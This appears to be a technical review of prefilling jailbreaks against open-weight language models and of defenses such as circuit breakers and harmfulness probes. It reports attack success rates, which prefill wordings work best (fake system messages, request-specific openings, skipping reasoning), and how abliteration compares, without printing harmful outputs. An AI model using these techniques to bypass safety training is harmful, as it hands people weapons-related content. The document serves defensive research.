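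Refusal training does give the chat model a weak tendency to refuse that the base model lacks. When Kwon blocked attention to the prefill, the tokens that continued the compliant answer became less likely. In the 1.5B chat model, about 24% of the probability those tokens lost went to words that begin a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model.

The chat results are less consistent in larger models. The 7B chat model still refused 24% of harmful requests after a prefill, and blocking attention reduced harmful content without increasing refusals. A 14B model refused 15% after a prefill, but Kwon didn't repeat the attention test on it. These details may not carry over to the largest open-weight models.

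The base-model control explains why a compliant opening is so effective, but it can't show whether training could overcome the effect, because a base model has never learned to abandon a harmful answer. To find that out, researchers have to train a model to abandon harmful answers it has begun.

Several training methods have had some success against prefilling. Qi and colleagues proposed training on examples that begin with harmful text and then refuse, which made their model much more resistant. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly this suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard training, and the models also resisted prefilling better.

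*SAVeR²* (2026) repeated the token-by-token KL measurement on a model that had learned to reason about safety. The divergence from the base model remained high throughout answers to safety-related requests but was low on general ones. This result counts against the stronger claim in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), which attributes the weak signal at later tokens to the structure of all language-model training, regardless of the alignment method. That structure may make deep alignment harder, but doesn't rule it out.

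Extending the effects of safety training beyond the first words is not always enough to stop prefilling attacks. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request and a decision before it replies. The changes from training are spread across the assessment, peak near the decision and then fade. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on what replaced it, although training had also made the replies more resistant. Someone who runs the weights can write the assessment and the decision as easily as any other opening.

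Lyu and colleagues most directly tested how far deeper training extends. They trained Llama 2 7B to refuse after harmful openings of 50 tokens. Attacks then succeeded 4% of the time with a 25-token prefill and 21% with a 100-token one, compared with 75% and 84% after ordinary refusal training. When they placed harmful text inside a refusal instead of at the start, attacks succeeded between 18% and 34% of the time. The model's resistance extended beyond the kind of opening it was trained on, but weakened as the text became less like its training examples.

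Both explanations are therefore partly right. Ordinary conditioning explains why models tend to continue a compliant opening, and the usual training examples explain why they so rarely turn back. But the two explanations have different implications for defenses. If the main problem is a lack of suitable examples, then training on varied compliant openings, a weight-level safeguard, should also protect a model from openings of other lengths and styles.

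If the larger obstacle is conditioning, the model's tendency to continue previous text, developers should expect gaps wherever an opening differs from the training examples. Closing those gaps could have side effects, because the same tendency keeps harmless answers coherent and makes legitimate prefills work. Defenses that don't depend on how the answer begins, such as a monitor that reads only the request, would then look more promising. But a monitor is a system-level safeguard, and so is the method Yang and colleagues use to restore refusals, which changes the model's activations as it runs but not its weights.

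## How often prefilling succeeded on Llama 3 and on later open-weight models

In December 2023, Vega and colleagues tested prefilling on two sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna, another early open-weight chat model, using 485 harmful requests. According to the classifier Llama Guard, Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers without an attack, but with prefilling, the attack success rate (ASR) was 66%. When one of the researchers labeled the answers by hand, the rate was 91%.

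Most of the gap comes from harmful answers that Llama Guard missed, but both figures have weaknesses. The researcher counted an answer as harmful even if the model backtracked after giving harmful content. The team had adjusted Llama Guard's instructions using answers to some of the same requests, so its ratings were not fully independent.

The ASR on Llama 2 depended heavily on the prefill's wording. Prefills that only agreed to help and restated the request had a hand-labeled ASR of 35%. The 91% rate came from prefills that went a few words further, leaving the model to finish a sentence that was already complying. On Llama 2 13B, the longer prefills raised the ASR from 23% to 51%, as measured with Llama Guard. On Vicuna, simple agreement worked about 85% of the time, and the longer prefills added less than one percentage point.

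### The Llama 3 demonstration

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 after what it described as extensive testing and fine-tuning on safe answers to risky requests. Haize Labs, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI models, soon showed that prefilling still worked. According to The Decoder's *A simple trick makes Meta's Llama 3 model go rogue*, Llama 3 normally refused harmful requests but often continued a harmful answer that someone else had begun.

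Haize Labs could generate the openings automatically by having another model, such as Mistral Instruct, write a harmful answer and then giving that text to Llama 3 as a prefill. Haize Labs called such a model "naive" because its makers had optimized it for helpfulness. Longer prefills generally worked better, and Llama 3 might still refuse after a very short one. But after an extremely long one, it warned about the amount of text and then refused.

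The Decoder calls the method remarkably simple, which fairly describes the effort involved. Vega and colleagues expected that a person could write an opening in under a minute. But neither demonstration measured whether the resulting answers were correct and useful.

Haize Labs concluded that language models may not understand what they are saying and cannot reflect on it as they write. The activation studies by Kwon and by Yang and colleagues support the narrower claim that models can comply with a request while still representing it as harmful.

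### How much of the answer the prefill supplies

A prefill taken from a harmful answer may already contain harmful information, so a judge that reads the prefill and continuation together could count the result as harmful even if the model added nothing. This becomes more likely as the prefill gets longer. A success rate that rises with prefill length could therefore mean that the model complies more often, or only that the attacker has written more of the answer. Also, an attacker who already has a model that will write the whole answer needs a second one only if it produces more informative or better-written answers than the first.

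Vega and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using openings that signaled compliance without giving the requested content. Their helper model sometimes wrote too much of the answer at first, so they gave it more examples to imitate until it stopped. Later, Yang and colleagues and Struppek and colleagues had the judge score only the text generated by the attacked model.

This rule can err in the other direction. Suppose someone asks for a bread recipe and prefills the ingredients and their quantities. The model then supplies the kneading time and oven temperature, which complete the recipe but might look too vague to a judge who never saw the ingredients. This is still the safer error when measuring what a model contributes.

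The objection does not explain most of the effect, because short openings with little content also work. In Qi and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2, the first five tokens had most of the effect. *Sockpuppetting*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested an unsophisticated attacker who tries three easily written prefills and succeeds if any of them works. The combined ASR was 90% on Llama 3.1 8B and 99% on Qwen3 8B. This was up to 38% better than the usual single opening, and up to 82% better than the paper's reproduction of GCG, an attack that uses repeated computation to find text that makes the model comply.

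On Gemma 7B, an older Google model, the same three prefills had a success rate of only 22%, although Qi and colleagues had found its alignment shallow too. A few simple prefills therefore don't always work against a model with shallow alignment.

### FAR.AI's test of 50 models

Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, published the most extensive measurements in February 2026. They tested 50 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai. Thirteen were base models, which have had no refusal training, so their results provide little information about it.

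The team designed 23 kinds of prefill, which they call strategies. Some simply agree to help, some claim authority or permission, some begin the answer itself, and some disguise their wording, for example by reversing the letters. None depends on the habits of a particular model. The team generated most of the prefills with an abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose weights had been edited to remove the internal direction associated with refusal. This let them generate prefills for harmful requests without the model refusing.

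With five variants of each strategy, every ClearHarm request had 115 prefilled runs and 115 matching runs without a prefill. Most of the 179 requests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two models judged the answers. gpt-oss-safeguard rated how much an answer would help with the harmful purpose, and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful or not. The main results use the stricter score, which counts an answer as a success only if both judges do.

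The table gives this score for eleven cases, rounded to whole percentages. "Five tries" with a prefill refers to the single strategy that worked best on that model. "115 tries" counts a success if any variant of any strategy worked.

| Model | Five tries, no prefill | Five tries, best strategy | 115 tries, no prefill | 115 tries, any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58% | 93% | 89% | 97% |
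| Llama 3.1 405B | 23% | 91% | 67% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 27% | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 88% | 81% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 54% | 96% | 83% | 99% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 8% | 92% | 9% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 74% | 16% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 87% | 7% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 32% | 1% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning prefilled | 1% | 17% | 1% | 25% |
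| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning left empty | 15% | 91% | 30% | 100% |

With all the strategies available, the attack succeeded on at least 96% of requests in nine of the eleven cases. The differences among those nine mean little, because with 179 requests, a rate of around 90% has a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points, not counting any mistakes by the judges.

### Models that often complied without a prefill

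Llama 3 8B gave a harmful answer to 89% of the requests when each was repeated 115 times without prefilling. Prefilling raised this to 97%, a gain of eight percentage points, compared with 91 points on Kimi K2 Thinking. With five tries, the gain on Llama 3 8B was larger, from 58% to 93%.

These baselines also show that a model refuses some requests more firmly than others. Llama 3 8B never gave a harmful answer to about 11% of the requests, even after 115 tries. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, a rate of 58% in five tries would mean about 16% per try, and 115 tries would almost certainly succeed on all of them. Prefilling reduced the share of requests that never succeeded to about 3%.

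The measured effect of prefilling also depends on the choice of requests. Struppek and colleagues repeated the test with the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, which cover subjects such as disinformation, hate and illegal goods. Without a prefill, 115 tries succeeded on 36% of these requests for Llama 3 70B, compared with 80% on ClearHarm. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 22%, compared with 83% on ClearHarm. With prefills, both models still answered at least 90% of the StrongREJECT requests, so the effect of prefilling is much clearer on StrongREJECT.

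*Sockpuppetting* reports a 90% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B with three prefills, but that rate does not by itself show how much the prefills contributed. In the FAR.AI study, the same model gave harmful answers to 67% of requests in five tries and 93% in 115 tries without any prefill, though the requests and scoring may differ between the two papers.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reuses the 23 strategies and measures how much a prefill raises the share of requests a model complies with. This isolates the effect of prefilling, but a model that rarely refuses even without a prefill can score as low as one that resists prefilling. By this measure, Llama 3 8B would score only 8 points over 115 tries, although it answered nearly every request. Readers therefore need the compliance rates both with and without a prefill to tell the two kinds of model apart.

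### Larger models were not more resistant

The Llama 3 family shows the effect of size most clearly because its chat models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. With every strategy available, all eight models had an attack success rate of 97% or 98%. Without a prefill, the largest model refused more reliably than the others, giving a harmful answer within five tries to 23% of requests, compared with 64% for the smallest.

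The largest Llama model is therefore better at refusing from the first word, but this did not help it when the start of its response was prefilled. Vega and colleagues had found that the 13B Llama 2 model resisted more often than the 7B one, which suggests some benefit from size, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

In one family, the Qwen3-2507 reasoning models, larger models were more vulnerable. The ASR with every strategy available was 70% at 4 billion parameters, 78% at 30 billion and 84% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest that architecture might explain this, because the two larger models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters are active for each token. However, gpt-oss also uses this design, and its two sizes gave very similar results. The researchers conclude that training data and alignment probably matter more than parameter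 count.

### The wording of the prefill

Across the six models that the team compared most closely, prefills that made a general promise to help succeeded on an average of about 20% of requests, and those that also named the subject of the request succeeded on 47%. The best strategy, which imitated an internal message from the system running the model, averaged 74%. Strategies that scrambled the text or broke it up generally did poorly. On the models that had shown the most resistance, prefills tailored to the model did better than general-purpose ones.

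A developer who tests a model only with a stock phrase of agreement would therefore underestimate the risk considerably. The best-strategy figures slightly overstate it, because the team picked the best of 23 strategies after seeing the results, and an attacker who had to choose one in advance might choose badly. But an attacker can easily try several on a home computer, and different strategies often succeed on different requests. On GLM-4.7, the best strategy succeeded on 74% of requests, and at least one strategy succeeded on 96%.

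### Reasoning models

With a reasoning model, an attacker can prefill either the reasoning or the final answer. Struppek and colleagues mainly prefilled the start of the reasoning. In most of these models, a successful attack produced harmful material in the reasoning, but the final answer was often a refusal. They still counted this as a success because the material was usually well organized, with numbered steps or working code. This is reasonable for someone running the model at home, who can read everything it writes. A hosted service that hides the reasoning would show only the refusal.

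Prefilling the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b mostly failed. The model usually explained briefly why it could not help and then refused, and the ASR was 25% with every strategy available. When the researchers left the reasoning stage empty and prefilled the final answer instead, the ASR was 100%. Removing the reasoning accounts for part of this increase, since leaving the stage empty without prefilling an answer raised the rate of harmful answers over 115 tries from under 1% to 30%. The model's resistance seems to depend heavily on reasoning about the request, which a user who controls the software can prevent.

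Trying to skip the reasoning worked on only some models. Earlier Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-R1 answered directly, often in less detail. The newer Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next models mostly reasoned anyway.

Qwen3-Next Thinking did comparatively well, with an ASR of 32% for the best strategy and 75% for all strategies combined. But these rates count an attack as successful only if both judges flagged the same answer. The best strategy succeeded on 88% of requests when judged by gpt-oss-safeguard alone, and on 97% when judged by Qwen3Guard alone. Neither judge flagged many requests without a prefill, so indiscriminate flagging doesn't explain these higher rates. The judges may have disagreed over reasoning that set out harmful material before a refusal. The model could therefore be much less resistant than it appears from the two-judge rates.

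The evidence for gpt-oss-120b is firmer. When its reasoning was prefilled, gpt-oss-safeguard alone rated attacks as successful on only 40% of requests, even with every strategy available. Qwen3Guard rated them as successful on 84%, but it also flagged answers to 47% of requests without any prefill, compared with 8% for gpt-oss-safeguard.

### The effect on the quality of answers

An attack is less useful if it makes the model less capable. Struppek and colleagues tested whether prefilling does this by adding prefills to harmless questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They tested only gpt-oss-120b and the two Qwen3-Next models because generating the long mathematical answers takes so much computation.

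When its reasoning stage was left empty, gpt-oss-120b scored 10 to 54 percentage points below its normal 96% on the mathematics problems with almost every strategy. On the science questions, it scored an average of about 15 points below its normal 70%. The Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing on the mathematics problems with most strategies, and the exceptions were mainly prefills with garbled text, which were poor attacks anyway. The drop in gpt-oss-120b's scores therefore seems to come largely from skipping the reasoning rather than from prefilling itself.

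The team argues that losing reasoning ability matters less for harmful requests that depend on factual knowledge, as most of their test requests did. They did not test specialized, multi-step technical problems, though they expect prefilling to work on them too. However, the mathematics scores suggest that an attacker who has to suppress a model's reasoning could get worse answers to such problems.

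### Comparison with abliterated models

Someone with the weights can also use an abliterated copy of the model, which needs no prefill. Struppek and colleagues ran publicly available abliterated copies of three models on the ClearHarm requests, five times each.

| Model | Abliterated, five tries | Prefilled, best strategy, five tries | Prefilled, any strategy, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78% | 32% | 75% |
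| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 92% | 87% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning left empty for the prefill) | 98% | 91% | 100% |

The study describes abliteration as roughly matching all the prefill strategies combined, but the prefilled models had 23 times as many attempts. When both had five attempts, abliteration did better than prefilling on all three models, and by a wide margin on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

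To compare quality, the team took each method's most helpful harmful answer to each request, favoring longer answers. They then asked GPT-5.2 which of the two was clearer, deeper and more complete, and asked again with the order reversed. GPT-5.2 chose the prefilled answer in 87% of cases for gpt-oss-120b. For Qwen3-Next, it chose the abliterated model's answer in 86% of cases for the Instruct version and 92% for the Thinking version.

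The selection favored prefilling, which had up to 115 answers per request to choose from. Abliteration's advantage on Qwen3-Next is therefore probably real, while the result for gpt-oss-120b is harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 judged how good the answers looked. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have required experts in sensitive subjects. Struppek and colleagues expect most of them to be largely correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions, but they give no direct evidence of this for dangerous subjects, where a fluent answer can contain errors that only a specialist would notice.

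The rest of the scoring was also automatic. The researchers read some of the answers and found a few scoring mistakes in each direction, but thought there were too few to change the overall pattern. Because of hardware limits, they ran DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking with weights compressed to 4 bits each, which makes a model easier to run but can change its behavior slightly. Many people who run large models at home also compress them this way.

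### Models released since

The newest models in the FAR.AI study date from late 2025. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters that DeepSeek released in April 2026. The study used 100 harmful requests and scored only the text the model added. Without a prefill, the model refused almost every request. A fixed phrase of agreement produced an ASR of 19%, and an opening written for the specific request produced 56%. These rates are close to the averages of 20% and 47% that Struppek and colleagues found for similar openings on earlier models.

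DeepSeek V4 Flash also judged the answers, including its own. One of the researchers rescored 100 of them by hand and agreed exactly in 92 cases, so the self-judging probably did not distort the result much. The team ran the model through DeepSeek's own service, which may apply extra protections. Someone running the weights at home could run the model without them and try far more openings per request.

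Brůna and colleagues also prefilled the model's reasoning. When they supplied a complete chain of harmful reasoning but let the model begin its own answer, the ASR stayed near zero. When they also supplied the opening of the answer, the ASR was higher than with the opening alone, with a maximum of 99% across the three models they tested.

The near-zero result is compatible with FAR.AI's success in prefilling the reasoning of other models because the tests differed. Struppek and colleagues let the model continue the reasoning and counted harmful material there. Brůna and colleagues supplied finished reasoning, so their model had only the answer to write and could still begin it with a refusal.

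The other two models tested are closed. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had an ASR of 78% with the fixed phrase and 83% with the specific opening. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the earlier Claude models that still accept prefills, had an ASR of 1% with both. Brůna and colleagues take Claude's result as evidence that developers can fix the vulnerability. The result is encouraging, but because the model was tested through a hosted service, it's unclear how much of the resistance comes from its weights and how much from other protections on the provider's servers.

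## Circuit breakers and how representation rerouting works

A circuit breaker is a defense that disrupts a model's internal representations when it begins to produce harmful content. It should work at any point in an answer, including after a prefill, whereas refusal training mainly affects how the answer starts. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, June 2024) introduced the idea. Its main method, representation rerouting (RR), is a weight-level safeguard.

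### Targeting the internal state instead of the attack

A model computes a representation, a vector of internal activations, for every token at every layer. Many different attacks can produce the same harmful answer, and Zou and colleagues argue that the representations behind that answer do not depend on the attack used. Refusal training makes a model less likely to reach these representations but leaves them intact. A circuit breaker changes them so that a model reaching them can no longer write a coherent harmful answer.

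A developer who trains a model against known attacks has to guess how people will attack it, while one who builds a circuit breaker needs good examples of harmful answers instead. The attacker also has more to overcome, because a long answer takes hundreds of steps and the breaker can interrupt it at any of them.

A prefill does not bypass this. The user chooses the opening tokens, but the model still computes representations for them and uses those representations to predict what comes next. If the opening contains enough harmful content, the model should reach the altered state while processing it. If the opening contains only an agreement to help, the breaker should act later, when the model starts to write harmful content.

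This protection depends on harmful answers having similar representations however they are produced, which is plausible but not guaranteed. A model might represent the same information differently in another language or in code, so researchers have to test how far the protection extends.

### The original model and the adapted copy

RR starts with two copies of a chat model that already has whatever refusal training its developer gave it. One copy stays frozen as a reference. The other gets low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small matrices $A$ and $B$ that change an existing weight matrix $W$ to

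$$W' = W + BA.$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, which contain far fewer numbers than $W$. Afterwards, the developer can add $BA$ to $W$ and publish the result as an ordinary model. The downloadable *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR* has about 8 billion parameters, like the original Llama 3 8B.

At each training step, both copies process the same text, and the training program compares their representations at layers 10 and 20. It pushes the adapted copy's representations away from the original's when the text is harmful and keeps them close otherwise. The adapters are in layers 0 to 20, so the later layers keep their original weights but receive altered input when the text is harmful.

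Zou and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, another open-weight chat model, for 150 steps with 16 examples per batch. Training took 20 minutes per model on a single data-center graphics processor, so cost is unlikely to stop a developer from using the method.

### The two sets of training text

The circuit-breaker set contains text that should trigger the defense. To create it, the team had a model without safeguards write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They then removed examples worded too similarly to the test requests.

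The retain set contains text that the model should handle the same way after training. It includes general conversations and XSTest, a dataset for detecting over-refusal. For Llama 3, it also includes examples of the model refusing harmful requests, so that representation rerouting wouldn't damage its existing refusal training.

Because Llama 3 is trained to refuse, its representations may partly reflect a tendency to refuse when it reads a harmful request before the answer. RR would then disrupt that tendency instead of harmful generation. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers without their requests in the circuit-breaker set. With no request to refuse, the frozen model's representations should be closer to those it has when writing harmful text. The model is in a similar state after a successful prefill.

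On Llama 3, adding text that bypasses refusal to the circuit-breaker set lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) across six tests from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable. A low ASR alone therefore doesn't show that a circuit breaker is good, because a developer can lower the ASR by accepting a less capable model.

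### The losses

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. RR uses one loss for each set. For harmful text, let $r_{\text{orig}}$ be the frozen model's representation and $r_{\text{cb}}$ the adapted copy's. The rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{cb}}\cdot r_{\text{orig}}}{\lVert r_{\text{cb}}\rVert_2\,\lVert r_{\text{orig}}\rVert_2}\right),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(u)=\max(0,u).$$

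The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, changing a representation from $(3,4)$ to $(4,-3)$ lowers its cosine similarity with the original from 1 to 0. Doubling the original to $(6,8)$ leaves the cosine at 1, because the cosine doesn't depend on length.

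The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so training does not push the vectors past orthogonal toward opposite directions.

For text in the retain set, the loss is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two representations, also called the L2 distance:

$$\mathcal{L}_r=\lVert r_{\text{orig}}-r_{\text{cb}}\rVert_2.$$

Unlike cosine, this distance also depends on length, so the copy has to match the original in both direction and size. The total loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

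$$\mathcal{L}=c_s\mathcal{L}_s+c_r\mathcal{L}_r,\qquad c_s=a\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right),\qquad c_r=a\,\frac{t}{2T}.$$

The constant $a$ was 10 for Llama 3 and 5 for Mistral. With $a=10$, the weight on disrupting harmful representations falls from 10 toward 5 during training, while the weight on preserving the others rises from 0 toward 5. The two models are identical before the first step, so their representations of the retain set already match.

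Suppose training is a quarter of the way through, so $t=T/4$. The weights are

$$c_s=10\left(1-\tfrac{1}{8}\right)=8.75,\qquad c_r=10\cdot\tfrac{1}{8}=1.25.$$

If the cosine on the harmful text is 0.4 and the distance on the retain text is 0.2, the loss is

$$8.75\times0.4+1.25\times0.2=3.5+0.25=3.75.$$

Nearly all of this loss comes from the harmful text, so the next update will mainly reduce the cosine. At the end of training, the same two measurements would give a loss of 3, a third of it from the retain text.

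The team also tried pushing harmful representations toward random vectors, a method adapted from research on making models forget dangerous knowledge. On Llama 3, two versions failed to train properly, and a third had an average ASR of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for RR. On Mistral, random vectors gave a lower ASR than RR but reduced the model's capability. RR's cosine loss therefore trains more reliably and preserves more of the model's capability, though it doesn't always block the most attacks.

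### Results against prefilling

The tests used requests and a classifier from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark. In its standard procedure, the model generates 512 tokens, always picking the most likely next token, and the classifier then labels whether the answer exhibits the harmful behavior. Zou and colleagues also checked the classifier's labels by hand.

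They prefilled every response with a sentence that agreed to help and restated the request, followed by a colon and a blank line. The prefill contained none of the requested content, so the model had to supply all of it.

The table shows the ASR with no attack, with this prefill, and with GCG, which searches for effective text by repeated computation. The average covers ten settings, including no attack. MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions in conversation, on a scale of 1 to 10.

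| Model | No attack | Prefilling | GCG | Average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.8% | 95.0% | 88.7% | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B, adversarially trained | 16.5% | 46.9% | 7.8% | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B with RR | 4.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 84.9% | 44.5% | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B with RR | 1.2% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 8.00 |
| Cygnet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 8.21 |

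On Mistral with representation rerouting (RR), the prefill did not change the attack success rate. On Llama 3 with RR, it raised the rate by about two percentage points, compared with more than 70 on the original model. This is the expected result if the defense acts on harmful content wherever it appears in the answer.

The Mistral model adversarially trained specifically against GCG resisted that attack slightly better than the RR model did, but prefilling still succeeded against it on nearly half of the requests. RR's training included neither kind of attack, and it worked reasonably well against both.

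The 3.3% rate for Llama 3 comes from one simple kind of prefill. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that prefills written for a specific request, which already include some of the requested content, can be more effective. Struppek and colleagues tried up to 115 prefills per request, so their much higher rates on other models are not directly comparable. Zou and colleagues were also testing their own method, and other researchers later tested the released models with stronger attacks.

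Two of the other attacks need access to the model's internals, which anyone who runs the weights has. One adjusts the vectors that represent the input until the model is likely to comply. RR reduced this attack's success rate on Llama 3 from 80.4% to 9.6%. The other shifts the model's activations away from refusal as it runs, and its success rate fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. The team used a standard version of the second attack, which was not designed to defeat circuit breakers.

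RR also worked on a model that accepts images. The attack altered an image until the model tended to begin its answer by agreeing. According to human labels, it succeeded on 91.0% of 133 harmful requests with the original model and 14.3% with RR.

### Cygnet

Cygnet is a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations. Its attack success rate was zero in every setting except the attack on input vectors, where it was 7.9%. Zou and colleagues call this a reduction of roughly two orders of magnitude, but the averages in the table fall from 38.1% to 0.8%, a factor of about 48.

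Cygnet also averaged 71.9 on a set of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 68.8 for the original Llama 3. RR alone slightly lowered that average, to 68.3. The other methods must therefore have contributed to Cygnet's capability and may have contributed to its safety. Because Zou and colleagues do not describe them in detail, Cygnet's results are weak evidence of what RR can achieve by itself.

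### Effects on harmless requests

RR had little effect on the models' scores on the general tests. The largest drop on the six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was about two points, on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage.

RR had a clearer effect on over-refusal. Zou and colleagues selected 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. RR nearly tripled Llama 3's refusal rate on these requests, from 2.2% to 6.2%, and raised Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. Both models still refused less often than the adversarially trained Mistral, at 10.6%, and Claude 3 Opus, a closed model from early 2024, at 20.6%.

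### Forced function calls

An AI agent acts by calling functions, such as one that sends an email or opens a web page. Developers can often force a model to call a particular function. For example, a travel app might make the model start its response with the name of a flight-search function and leave it to fill in the dates and destination. This works like a prefill because someone else has already decided that the model will act.

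Zou and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests for function calls, in areas such as fraud and harassment. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the model complied.

| Llama 3 8B | Free to decide | Forced to call the function |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 82% |
| With a safety prompt | 29% | 78% |
| With RR | 8% | 14% |

The safety prompt halved compliance when the model was free to decline but had almost no effect once the model had to make the call. Refusal training behaves similarly under prefilling. RR reduced compliance substantially in both cases, although the 14% rate is based on only 100 requests, so its margin of error is about seven percentage points. The RR model did slightly better than the original on a standard test of ordinary function calling.

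The team had added harmful function calls to the circuit-breaker set for this test, so the result does not show that RR trained only on text protects against harmful actions. They generated the training examples separately and removed those that closely resembled the test requests.

### What happens while the model reads a prefill

If RR works as intended, a harmful prefill should change the model's representations before the model writes anything. To check this, Zou and colleagues gave the same harmful prefill to the original and RR versions of Llama 3 and compared their representations token by token.

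At layer 5, the two models' representations remained similar. From layer 10, the first layer targeted in training, the cosine similarity between them began to fall sharply while the models were still processing the prefill. The RR model's representations also became much larger in norm, although the rerouting loss does not depend on norm. The same thing happened in Mistral.

When the team disguised the spelling of the word that made another prefill harmful, Mistral's representations changed later, mainly after it had begun to generate text. So the circuit breaker can still act if the prefill itself doesn't trigger it, but the model may write some of the answer first.

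The team published these measurements for only a few prefills, so the measurements illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it works. They fit the earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that ordinary models still carry signs of harm after a prefill but comply anyway. RR makes harmful content disrupt the answer even when the model fails to refuse.

### Harms outside the training set

To test how far the protection extends, Zou and colleagues divided the circuit-breaker set into six categories of harm. They trained a separate Llama 3 model on each category and tested it on all six categories, averaging the ASR over the same six tests as before.

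Each model resisted attacks well in the category it was trained on. Its resistance in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to its training examples. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, protected against other harms better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Protection carried over between categories relatively well on Mistral.

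RR therefore seems to generalize better to new attacks than to new kinds of harm. A developer who leaves a subject out of the circuit-breaker set can't assume the defense will cover it. This matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer can't add a missing subject to copies that people have already downloaded.

Covering everything also takes more than adding examples. Zou and colleagues designed RR for content that a model should never produce, but some information, such as how a toxin affects the body, can be useful to a doctor and dangerous in other hands. RR acts on the text, which may be the same in both cases, so a developer has to decide whether to block it for everyone.

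### Monitoring representations with a probe

A developer can also monitor harmful representations instead of changing them, and stop the model when they appear. Zou and colleagues tested this with harmfulness probes, which read the model's activations at one layer for every token of the answer. They trained the probes on the same two sets of text. If a probe flagged any generated token, the software stopped the model and replaced its answer with a refusal.

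Checking every token can cause many false alarms. If a probe had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each harmless token, it would stop about 5% of harmless 500-token answers. For a fair comparison, the team set each probe's threshold so that it blocked about as many WildChat requests as RR did.

They tested two types of probe: a linear one and a small neural network. The rates below are averages over five settings.

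| Defense | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Neural-network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| RR | 11.2% | 3.1% |

RR did better on average, but the neural-network probe came fairly close and beat RR in two of the five settings on Mistral. The attackers did not know about the probe or try to evade it, so the results probably overstate how well it works. None of the five settings tested prefilling.

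For an open-weight model, the more important difference is where each defense operates. The probe is a system-level safeguard that a provider can combine with RR on a server but a home user can leave out. RR changes how the model computes its answer, so it remains active in standard software unless the user alters the model.

### What a broken-off answer looks like

When RR works during an attack, the model often begins a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text. For example, if a developer had trained a model to block bread recipes, its answer after a prefill might begin "Mix the flour with" and then repeat fragments of words until it reaches the length limit.

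The rerouting loss leads to this kind of output because it only requires the new representation to be orthogonal to the old one, without specifying what the model should write instead. Zou and colleagues suggest that a future version could steer the model toward a refusal or the token that ends the answer. Either would be clearer for someone whose harmless request had triggered the defense.

Broken-off answers also make over-refusal harder to measure, since gibberish contains no refusal phrases. For the RR models, the team therefore looked at perplexity as well as keywords. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token,

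$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}S_t\right),$$

and is usually high for meaningless text.

The HarmBench classifier scores gibberish as safe because its instructions require an unambiguous instance of the harmful behavior and exclude vague or very short ones. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reprints these instructions. They are reasonable for measuring whether the attacker got what they wanted, since a meaningless answer is no more useful to them than a refusal.

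However, a defense that broke the model would also get an excellent score. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, make this criticism of earlier research on defenses against abliteration, and separately measure whether answers are coherent and direct. The general tests make it unlikely that RR broke the model in general, but they can't show whether it responds to harmful requests with a clear refusal or gibberish.

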